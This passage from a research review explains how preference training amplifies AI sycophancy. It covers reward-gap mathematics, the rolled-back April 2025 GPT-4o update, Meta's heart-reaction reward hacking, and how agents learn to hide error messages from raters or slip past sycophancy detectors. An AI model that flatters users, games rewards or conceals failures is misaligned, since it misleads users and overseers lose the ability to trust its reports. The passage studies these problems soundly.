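change in agreement = Cov₀(A, exp(η·r)) / Z

Since Z is positive, training increases agreement exactly when agreement and the exponentiated reward, exp(η·r), have a positive covariance under the starting policy. This means agreeing responses must have a higher average exp(η·r) than responses overall. The derivation uses no special property of agreement, so the same condition holds for length, confidence or any other bounded trait.

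For a trait that is either present or absent, the result is easier to read in terms of odds. Let p be the starting rate of agreement, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(η·r) over agreeing and correcting responses. Then

new odds of agreement = p / (1 − p) · m₁ / m₀

Suppose the starting policy agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing response scores 1 point higher than every correcting response. The ratio m₁/m₀ is then e^η. At a pressure of η = 1, the odds of agreement rise from 0.43 to 1.16, so the policy agrees 54% of the time. At η = 2, the odds reach 3.17, and the policy agrees 76% of the time.

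Under weak optimisation the condition becomes simpler still. When η is small, exp(η·r) is close to 1 + η·r, and the change in agreement is approximately

η · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The bracketed term is the reward gap. If it is positive, a little optimisation makes the policy more sycophantic. In the example, a pressure of 0.1 should add 0.1 × 0.21 × 1, or 2.1 percentage points. The exact increase is also 2.1 points.

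The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the policy agrees half the time and close to zero when it hardly ever agrees. Training therefore has little to amplify in a model that almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes. The table holds the reward gap at 1 and varies the starting rate of agreement.

| Starting agreement | Pressure 1 | Pressure 2 | Pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |
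| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 98% |

The protection weakens as pressure rises, because each unit of pressure multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the starting rate. Repeated rounds with the same gap add up in the same way.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule, but with ranks in place of rewards. A response is selected if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its chance of selection depends on U, the share of the starting policy's responses that it scores at least as high as. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is n · Cov₀(A, U^(n−1)). In the example, best-of-n returns a correction only if all n draws are corrections, so the agreement rate is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, or 76% for n = 4. Shrinking the reward gap from 1 to 0.01 would not change this rate, but it would almost eliminate the effect on the KL-penalised policy.

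### Rare responses with extreme rewards

A positive reward gap determines the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. As η grows, exp(η·r) shifts weight toward the highest rewards, so a few high-reward responses can outweigh the average.

Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. For example, if every agreeing response earns 1, while 99% of corrections earn 0 and 1% earn 5, the average reward is 0.95 higher for agreement than for correction. From a starting rate of 30%, agreement rises to 39% at a pressure of 0.5, then falls to 32% at a pressure of 1 and 1.4% at a pressure of 2, because the few corrections that earn 5 come to dominate.

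Swapping the two groups gives a more worrying case. Corrections now always earn 1, while one agreeing response in a hundred earns 5 and the other agreeing responses earn nothing. Corrections earn more on average, so light optimisation looks like an improvement, with agreement falling from 30% to 22% at a pressure of 0.5. But at a pressure of 2, agreement rises to 93%. A developer who saw sycophancy decline early in training could not safely conclude that it would keep declining.

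### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The Bradley-Terry model links the reward gap back to the labels, because it equates reward differences with the log-odds of raters' choices. To compare agreeing with correcting responses, take all mixed pairs, meaning pairs with one response of each kind, and average. If raters' choices really follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then

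reward gap = average over mixed pairs of ln( P(agreeing response wins) / P(correcting response wins) )

A gap of 1 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 73% of the time in every mixed pair. Raters who side with whatever the user believes produce a positive gap for users on both sides of a debate, so balancing the topics or political views in a data set would not remove the bias.

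The 2026 figures look different when only mixed pairs are counted. In most HH-RLHF pairs, either both responses wrongly agreed or neither did, and such pairs contribute nothing to the gap. In the mixed pairs, raters chose the wrongly agreeing response 58% of the time (8.8 cases for every 6.4 in which they rejected it), compared with 55% for Chatbot Arena and 50% for Community Alignment. If 58% held uniformly, the gap would be about 0.32, and a policy that started at 30% agreement would reach 91% with β at 0.1. This conversion is rough, because the pairs also differed in ways unrelated to agreement and the grader makes mistakes. It still shows that an overall difference of only 2.3 points could lead to a large increase in agreement.

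Raters can choose agreement more often than correction even when corrections receive the higher average reward, because log-odds give great weight to near-unanimous choices. Suppose that 80% of agreeing responses are plausible and beat corrections 65% of the time, while the other 20% are blatantly wrong and win only 2% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing response in 52% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning is −0.28, so corrections receive the higher average reward.

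Even so, this would offer little protection. At an optimisation pressure of 0.1, agreement falls from 30% to 29.7%, as expected from the negative gap, but at a pressure of 1 it rises to 39% because optimisation has discarded the blatant errors and kept the plausible ones.

Real choices rarely follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues give a bound for this situation. If all the relevant probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are wrong by ε on average, then

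reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1, an average error of two percentage points subtracts up to 0.22. A strong bias among raters therefore guarantees a biased reward, but a weak one may not. In one counterexample with four responses, the average log-odds is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

Why raters favour agreement is less clear. They may find a supportive answer kinder, even when they do not share the user's belief. They may also prefer answers that match their own opinions, which leads them to choose the agreeing answer whenever they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

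The existing data sets do not show whether people prefer agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena voters, who are the site's own users, preferred agreeable answers to mistaken moral claims by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the HH-RLHF crowdworkers. Over all claims, though, the crowdworkers preferred agreement more. The data sets also differ in their users, topics and instructions, so a proper test would give the same responses to prompt writers and to independent raters.

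### Measuring the gap in public reward models

To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. A language model wrote 128 responses to each prompt, 64 when told to support the user's position and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

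The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, a share that was similar for all three reward models regardless of size. On most prompts, the corrections scored higher on average, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there.

That split fits the mixed results from 2023. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-n selection with Claude 2's preference model made responses less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave biased feedback more often. It was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must also have contributed.

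Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They divided the prompts by sign and applied best-of-n to a different language model. Sycophancy rose with n where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative. This match follows partly from the test's design, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the test does show that the sign of a gap measured on one model's instructed responses can predict the direction of change in another model's ordinary ones.

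The instructions also weaken the experiment. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and assertively than one told to check facts, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some of the positive gaps may therefore reflect a preference for style.

Best-of-n does not update the policy, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a similar drift during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with AI judges whose written criteria emphasised either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. After 10 steps, the models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to show the opposite. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps and 3.0 after 1,000, by which time it was positive for all 20 values.

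The researchers had picked those values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, while 20 randomly chosen values produced differences in both directions. The experiment therefore shows a bias growing under optimisation, but not how common such biases are. It also qualifies a suggestion by Shapira and colleagues that feedback from rules or models could avoid inheriting annotators' biases, because one set of AI-written criteria, for the value of social harmony, rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

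### The smallest sufficient penalty

If raters' preferences are hard to change, developers can adjust the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for a policy that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting policy did and is as close as possible to the ordinary trained policy, as measured by KL divergence.

KL divergence separates into one part that depends on the overall split between agreeing and correcting responses, and another that depends on the distribution within each group. The constraint applies only to the overall split, so the closest acceptable policy keeps the distribution within each group as it was after training and lowers the total probability of agreement to p.

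Subtracting a constant c from the reward of every agreeing response has this effect. The odds of agreement become

p / (1 − p) · (m₁ / m₀) · exp(−η·c)

They return to their starting value when exp(η·c) = m₁/m₀. If training would not have raised agreement in the first place, no penalty is necessary. The smallest sufficient penalty is therefore

c = max{ 0, (1/η) · ln(m₁/m₀) }

In the example with a constant gap of 1, m₁/m₀ is e^η, so c equals 1 at any pressure. The penalty cancels the gap, and agreement stays at 30% instead of rising to 54% or 76%. With extreme rewards, the right penalty depends on the pressure. In the case where one agreeing response in a hundred earns 5, c is zero at a pressure of 1 and about 1.7 at a pressure of 2, so a penalty calibrated early in training would be too small later.

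The correction has limits even in theory. It stops training from adding sycophancy but leaves the original 30% unchanged. It also applies only to prompts that contain a false belief, so developers need to know which beliefs are false, or they will penalize models for agreeing with users who are right. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, and a single shared penalty controls agreement only on average.

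Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty in training. The nearest evidence comes from Papadatos and Freedman's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise sycophancy inside a reward model, and subtracted its output from the reward. They then asked a chat model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As n increased, best-of-n selection made the feedback follow the user's opinion more closely under the original reward, but less so under the corrected one. They tested only up to n = 32, a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

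A penalty on agreement needs a detector to identify which responses agree, and this detector becomes part of the evaluator. Training will exploit its errors just as it would those of the reward model. Agreement is easy to disguise, since a response can endorse a belief through selective framing or by leaving out the main objection.

Suppose again that the gap is a constant 1 and the penalty is 1, and that the detector misses one agreeing response in ten, so 27% of the starting policy's responses agree openly and 3% agree subtly. The penalty cancels the advantage of open agreement, but subtle agreement keeps its full reward.

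| Pressure | Agreement according to the detector | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 30% |
| 1 | 26% | 33% |
| 2 | 23% | 41% |
| 5 | 5% | 87% |

At a pressure of 5, sycophancy as measured by the detector has nearly disappeared, but actual sycophancy has almost tripled. A larger penalty would not help, because it would not apply to the responses the detector misses.

Sycophancy detectors can also flag answers that aren't sycophantic. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) tested four common indicators of social sycophancy by rewording human answers to sound more receptive to the other person's view while keeping the same conclusions. The measured sycophancy went up. A penalty based on these indicators would teach a model to be curt, even when it was already correcting the user.

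Current graders also disagree with one another. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same 28,402 responses, one flagged 42% for inappropriate agreement and the other two flagged 31% and 32%. Their main grader had matched the majority view of human judges on 92% of 299 test items, so graders can disagree considerably on other responses even when one scores well on a small test set.

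### Raters under strain

Sycophancy is a bias towards responses that agree with the user's beliefs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that changes in raters' psychological state are another source of bias. They suggest that people who label distressing material for long periods may come to favour responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation, whether or not those responses endorse any belief.

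Their model is simple. Let p₀ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers a given response, δ the shift in that probability under strain, and f the fraction of labels that raters produce in the strained state. The overall probability is then

p₀ + f·δ

If strain affects 20% of labels and shifts each affected choice by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47 on average. The reward difference changes by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. With β at 0.1, that change multiplies the odds of the favoured response by about 3.3.

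Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not remove the shift, even if they worked independently. Shared conditions also make raters' errors correlated. For groups of n raters with a correlation of ρ within each group, a standard formula from survey statistics divides the actual number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ to get the effective number. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to measure. It can also defeat quality checks based on agreement between raters, since raters under the same strain may make the same biased choice.

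Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires companies' private records of who labelled what and when. The others concern the models. For example, an affected model should offer much more validation than practical guidance when a user is in distress, but behave normally on neutral questions.

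The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, split equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. It would sample at least five responses per prompt and measure features such as how soon validation appears and how often responses move on to advice. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model.

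Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on data. The paper reports no results from the pilot, and its values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative. The evidence that annotators work under psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbot answers. A positive pilot would show only that the audit can detect differences in emotional style between training stages. To attribute those differences to raters' states, researchers would need the private labelling records or a controlled experiment in which the same people rate responses under different conditions.

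## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Users give these ratings to answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters favour agreement most in that setting.

### The rollout and the rollback

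OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Its fullest account of what followed is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May. Besides flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI admits that it had not made their requests for deeply personal advice a primary focus.

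OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. This quickly reduced the unwanted behaviour without retraining. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Several rewards at once

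ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals. OpenAI lists whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written principles for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape the resulting model. OpenAI gives neither the weights nor the formula, but the simplest way to combine signals is a weighted sum:

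r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

The reward gap for any trait is then the weighted sum of the gaps in the separate signals. A signal that penalizes sycophancy outweighs one that rewards it only if its weighted gap is larger. That gap depends on how much the signal's scores vary as well as on its weight, so a signal whose scores vary ten times as much has the same influence at a tenth of the weight.

A balance like this can tip suddenly. Suppose that the primary signal, after weighting, scores agreement with a false belief 1 point below a correction, and that two proposed changes to the training each add 0.6 to the gap. Suppose also that the starting model agrees 30% of the time and that β is 0.1. The formula from the previous section then gives these results:

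| Changes included | Combined reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1.0 | 0.002% |
| Either one alone | −0.4 | 0.8% |
| Both | +0.2 | 76% |

An engineer who tested each change separately would see agreement stay below 1% both times.

OpenAI's explanation of the update has the same form as the preceding example, whose numbers are invented. The update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

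### What OpenAI established

OpenAI knows what it changed, which tests it ran and why it launched the update, but it is less sure what caused the sycophancy. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that each change "may have played a part". The company could have measured how much the thumbs signal mattered by running an ablation, retraining the model without that one change and comparing the results. It published no ablation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the signal was the main cause, a minor one or harmful only in combination with the other changes. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

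OpenAI's two posts also seem to differ on whether training on thumbs ratings was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter, earlier post, described the ratings as something OpenAI already used to teach its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The post of 2 May called them an "additional reward signal" introduced with the update. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. OpenAI may have used them before in another way, such as to choose examples to imitate, but neither post confirms this.

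This episode is at most evidence of amplification. For the error to reinforce itself, ratings of the sycophantic version would have to be used to train a later model, and OpenAI has not reported that they were.

### The same evaluator for training and release

Before a launch, OpenAI ran safety tests, offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, hands-on checks by expert testers, and A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their behaviour with that of users who had the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between side-by-side answers, and usage patterns.

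The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the ones required for deployment measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had therefore used users' approval both as a reward in training and as evidence for release. Suppose that an update makes answers 1 point less useful but 3 points more flattering, and that users' approval reflects the sum. Approval rises by 2 points, so training rewards the change and the A/B test shows an improvement. A larger test would measure the 2-point rise more precisely but still not reveal that usefulness had fallen.

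Such a test can reveal a gap between the reward model and its raters, since a model that has merely learned to exploit a predictor of thumbs-ups will disappoint actual users. But because those users are also the raters, the test can't reveal a gap between what they approve of and the real goal. This limitation would remain even if OpenAI were wrong about the cause. If fresher data had made the model sycophantic, users who enjoyed the agreement would still have approved of it.

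The expert testers were the only check that gave a warning, and accounts differ on how clear it was. OpenAI says that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, a New York Times investigation reported that a version with the internal label "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, but that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

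### Training on heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a Meta experiment that varied the weight on user approval. They measured approval by the heart that people can attach to a message from the Meta AI assistant. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would get a heart, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, and only the weight on hearts differed. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the trade-off between the three rewards was made across the model as a whole rather than within each answer.

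| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The optimised models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

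The live A/B test compared versions by the hearts they received, with at least a million prompts for each. The version that did best on this measure had the lowest helpfulness score and was the only one with visible reward hacking. Han and colleagues identified the problem because they also read the responses and scored helpfulness and safety separately.

Han and colleagues' reward model predicted users' reactions well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But it was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. Han and colleagues recommend using it as a release test only alongside independent checks, and suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores well on helpfulness. They did not measure agreement with false beliefs, so the experiment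 supports the general mechanism OpenAI proposed but does not show that it caused the GPT-4o incident.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

OpenAI's explanation depends on users rewarding agreement. Several controlled studies have since tested this, mostly with personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Some participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma, and 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated responses that took their side 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions. Participants who received sycophantic responses were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends.

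However, the comparison chatbot in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so the difference in ratings may partly reflect a dislike of condemnation. The experiments also recorded only participants' intention to return, not actual visits.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) added a neutral chatbot that offered several perspectives without taking a side. In random order, 500 people talked briefly to unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say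 it gave the most useful advice.

Making a model more sycophantic does not always raise its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Participants rated the version instructed to put accuracy before agreement lower than the default, by 0.78 points for respect and 0.64 for satisfaction on five-point scales. But the two versions instructed to be more sycophantic did not score significantly higher than the default. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time, the default 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

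Naveed and Fain's study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed small differences. Its results may also differ from those of Ibrahim and colleagues because the baselines differed. Ibrahim and colleagues used a second model call to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's answers, whereas Naveed and Fain's default GPT-5.4-mini already agreed with users' stated views more than 70% of the time. If so, users may rate an agreeable model lower when it is made more candid, but not much higher when it is made more flattering. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from warmth, so a candid assistant with a kinder tone might lose less approval.

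The task matters too. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solving technical problems gave the less sycophantic of two chatbots higher ratings for offering alternative ideas, for their own improvement and for engagement. Their ratings of helpfulness and reliability did not clearly differ between the two, and many attributed any difference they noticed to their own prompting. These studies make OpenAI's assumption plausible for personal conversations, but none of them counted thumbs-up clicks, so they don't measure the bias in OpenAI's data.

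### Changes after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including personality, deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates. The first commitment addresses the April failure most directly, because it lets expert judgment override user approval.

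OpenAI also promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback. This would help if people tired of flattery, but they may not tire of it soon. Ibrahim and colleagues also assigned people to chatbots for 12 conversations over three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful than people with the neutral one found theirs, and they felt increasingly understood. By the end they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. A survey of satisfaction with the chatbot would not have detected this effect.

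For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, explains that OpenAI scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a training signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Early A/B tests compared the main GPT-5 model with the GPT-4o version then in service, not the one withdrawn in April. Sycophantic responses from the GPT-5 model were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

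These are large improvements on OpenAI's own measure. A sycophancy score in the reward has the same weakness as the penalties on agreement described earlier, since training still favours any sycophancy the scorer misses. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scorer for the evaluation. If it did, the evaluation would miss the same cases.

OpenAI continued to adjust the model's personality in response to user feedback. It later made GPT-5 warmer because people had found it too formal, and said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to an announcement quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on its developer forum. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced tests for emotional reliance, a related risk. The seven main safety points at the start of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) do not mention sycophancy. The card reports that the model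 did better than its predecessor on emotional reliance among users under 18. These tests used deliberately difficult conversations, so the results do not indicate how common the problem is in ordinary use.

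## Evaluators who cannot check the work

The users who rated GPT-4o could read its answers but often could not see the work behind them. When ChatGPT searches the web, its users do not see the pages it reads, yet they can still press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Coding agents run commands in the background and then report what they did. A rater may have ten minutes to judge a program that would take an hour to test properly. Such a rater can have the right standards and still reward a bad program, because they have to guess whether it works.

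### Scoring by appearance

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from guesses of this sort. Their model separates a run, meaning everything that happened while the system worked, from the part of it that the rater sees. Each run s has a true return G(s), the total reward it deserves by the rater's own values. The rater sees something less, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which runs could have produced it. The run's apparent return is an average over those possibilities:

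G_obs(s) = average of G(s′) over the runs s′ that the rater thinks may have happened, given what s looks like

The rater then chooses between two runs according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent returns in place of true ones. If a given run always looks the same to the rater, a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons learns the apparent return G_obs, up to a constant. If a reward model or DPO treats the choices as if the rater had seen everything, it cannot recover the true return G.

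The rater can be wrong in either direction:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Lang and colleagues define two faults, both relative to some reference policy, using four averages over the runs that a policy produces: its true return J, its apparent return J_obs, and its errors Ē⁺ and Ē⁻.

A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average apparent return and its average overestimation error (how much the rater overrates it) are both higher than the reference policy's.

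A policy shows **overjustification** if the rater underestimates its return less, on average, than that of the policy it is compared with, but its average true return is also lower. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Neither definition mentions intention. A policy can be deceptive in this sense simply because training made runs with misleading logs more common.

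The main theorem compares a policy that is truly optimal with one that is optimal for appearances. If neither policy is optimal by the other standard, the policy that is optimal for appearances must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly optimal one. The proof is short. For any single run, the apparent return minus the true return equals E⁺ − E⁻, so for any policy

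J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻

The policy chosen to look best to the evaluator has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly optimal policy, so its J_obs − J is larger. Because this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, the policy must also have a higher Ē⁺, a lower Ē⁻, or both. A higher Ē⁺ together with the higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation, and a lower Ē⁻ together with the lower J is called overjustification.

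The theorem does not quantify the damage, and it describes the result of perfect optimisation on unlimited data. It also assumes that raters calculate expected values correctly from their beliefs. Real people don't, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### Hiding an error message

Suppose an agent installs a program and a rater reads the log. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1. The installer prints only errors, so a success leaves a quiet log. But the agent can also send error messages to /dev/null, a destination that discards whatever it receives, and then a failure leaves a quiet log as well. If the rater thinks that a quiet log means success 80% of the time, a hidden failure has an apparent return of

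0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

The rater estimates the return of a hidden failure at 0.6, but its true return is −1, an overestimate of 1.6. The rater correctly gives a visible failure −1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater therefore prefers the hidden failure to the visible one 83% of the time.

Optimisation then amplifies the difference. Suppose the installation cannot succeed on a particular machine, and the starting policy hides the error 5% of the time. The optimal policy hides it 21% of the time when the KL coefficient β is 1, and 97% of the time when β is 0.25.

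When a policy can hide its errors, training also no longer gives it a reason to avoid them. The table compares a careful policy that succeeds 90% of the time and leaves its errors visible with a careless one that succeeds 50% of the time and hides them.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, errors visible | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 |
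| Careless, errors hidden | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The careless policy scores higher because of how its work looks, and it would score 0.6 even if it never succeeded. This is deceptive inflation, and it also meets the literal definition of overjustification, although the policy does nothing to justify its work. Its underestimation error is lower only because it has fewer successes for the rater to underrate.

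In this example, a more suspicious rater would still reward hiding failures unless they were certain that a quiet log meant failure. If raters learned that only half of quiet logs were successes, they would score a quiet log at 0, which is still 1 point above a visible failure. Lang and colleagues show that the gap between true and apparent returns closes for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly which policy produced the run, but they call that case unrealistic.

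These numbers are illustrative. In the version that Lang and colleagues analyse, the agent installs graphics drivers and then, optionally, CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics chips. A successful CUDA installation always appears in the log, so a quiet log means that the agent either skipped CUDA or hid a failure. The drivers are worth 1, a working CUDA installation 10 and a failed one −5, and hiding the failure costs a further r because the user dislikes it. When CUDA is worth attempting, ordinary RLHF learns to hide failures if the rater's probability that a quiet log conceals one is below

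5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the threshold is 83%, so a rater who thinks the agent is probably hiding something can still end up training it to hide. In simulated training, the policy switched exactly where the formula predicted.

A very suspicious rater causes a different problem, called overjustification. Suppose that CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should skip it, but the rater is 90% sure that a quiet log means a hidden failure. Skipping has a true return of 1 but an apparent return of −4.4, while attempting the installation with errors visible has a true and apparent return of −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding a failure.

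When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, ordinary RLHF never trains the agent to skip CUDA, whatever the rater believes. If the agent attempts the installation and hides any errors, the log either shows a success or matches the log from skipping, so the attempt always looks at least as good to the rater.

### Modelling the rater's beliefs

Part of the problem is that the learning method treats the rater's choices as if they were based on everything that happened. Lang and colleagues tried to correct this with a modified method that still learns a reward for each state of the computer, but predicts the rater's choices from the average return under the rater's beliefs about what happened. They used a simulated rater with known beliefs and gave the method the exact choice probabilities for every pair of runs.

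The experiments covered the CUDA task and a second task in which the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. In the second task, the log is quiet by default both when NumPy installs successfully and when the agent skips it. The agent can prove a success by switching on verbose logging, but the user dislikes the long log. The last column of the table shows how much true return ordinary RLHF loses compared with the best policy.

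| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a quiet log | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Loss under ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to hide a failure | Install, show errors | Install, hide errors | Install, hide errors | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to hide a failure | Skip | Install, show errors | Skip | 3.5 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to mean success | Install, default log | Skip | Install, default log | 2.0 |
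| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to mean success | Install, default log | Install, verbose log | Install, default log | 0.5 |

Modelling the beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases. The third row shows perhaps the most striking failure of ordinary RLHF. The rater trusts quiet logs so much that the agent does best by never installing NumPy, since it still gets the credit.

The remaining failure comes from missing information, not from a poor learning method. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the rater's choices depend only on an average of the rewards for the two outcomes. If the rater considers them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the choices perfectly. A reward of 0 for success with errors visible and 20 for success with errors suppressed fits just as well, no matter how many comparisons the rater makes,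 and training on that reward teaches the agent to suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even when the learner knows the rater's beliefs, the rater's choices do not fully determine the returns. The returns can still differ by a constant, or by any change that keeps the expected return of every possible observation the same. The NumPy task allows no change of the second kind, but the 10% CUDA case does, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. In another of their examples, a reward that fits the choices leads to a policy even worse than the one from ordinary RLHF.

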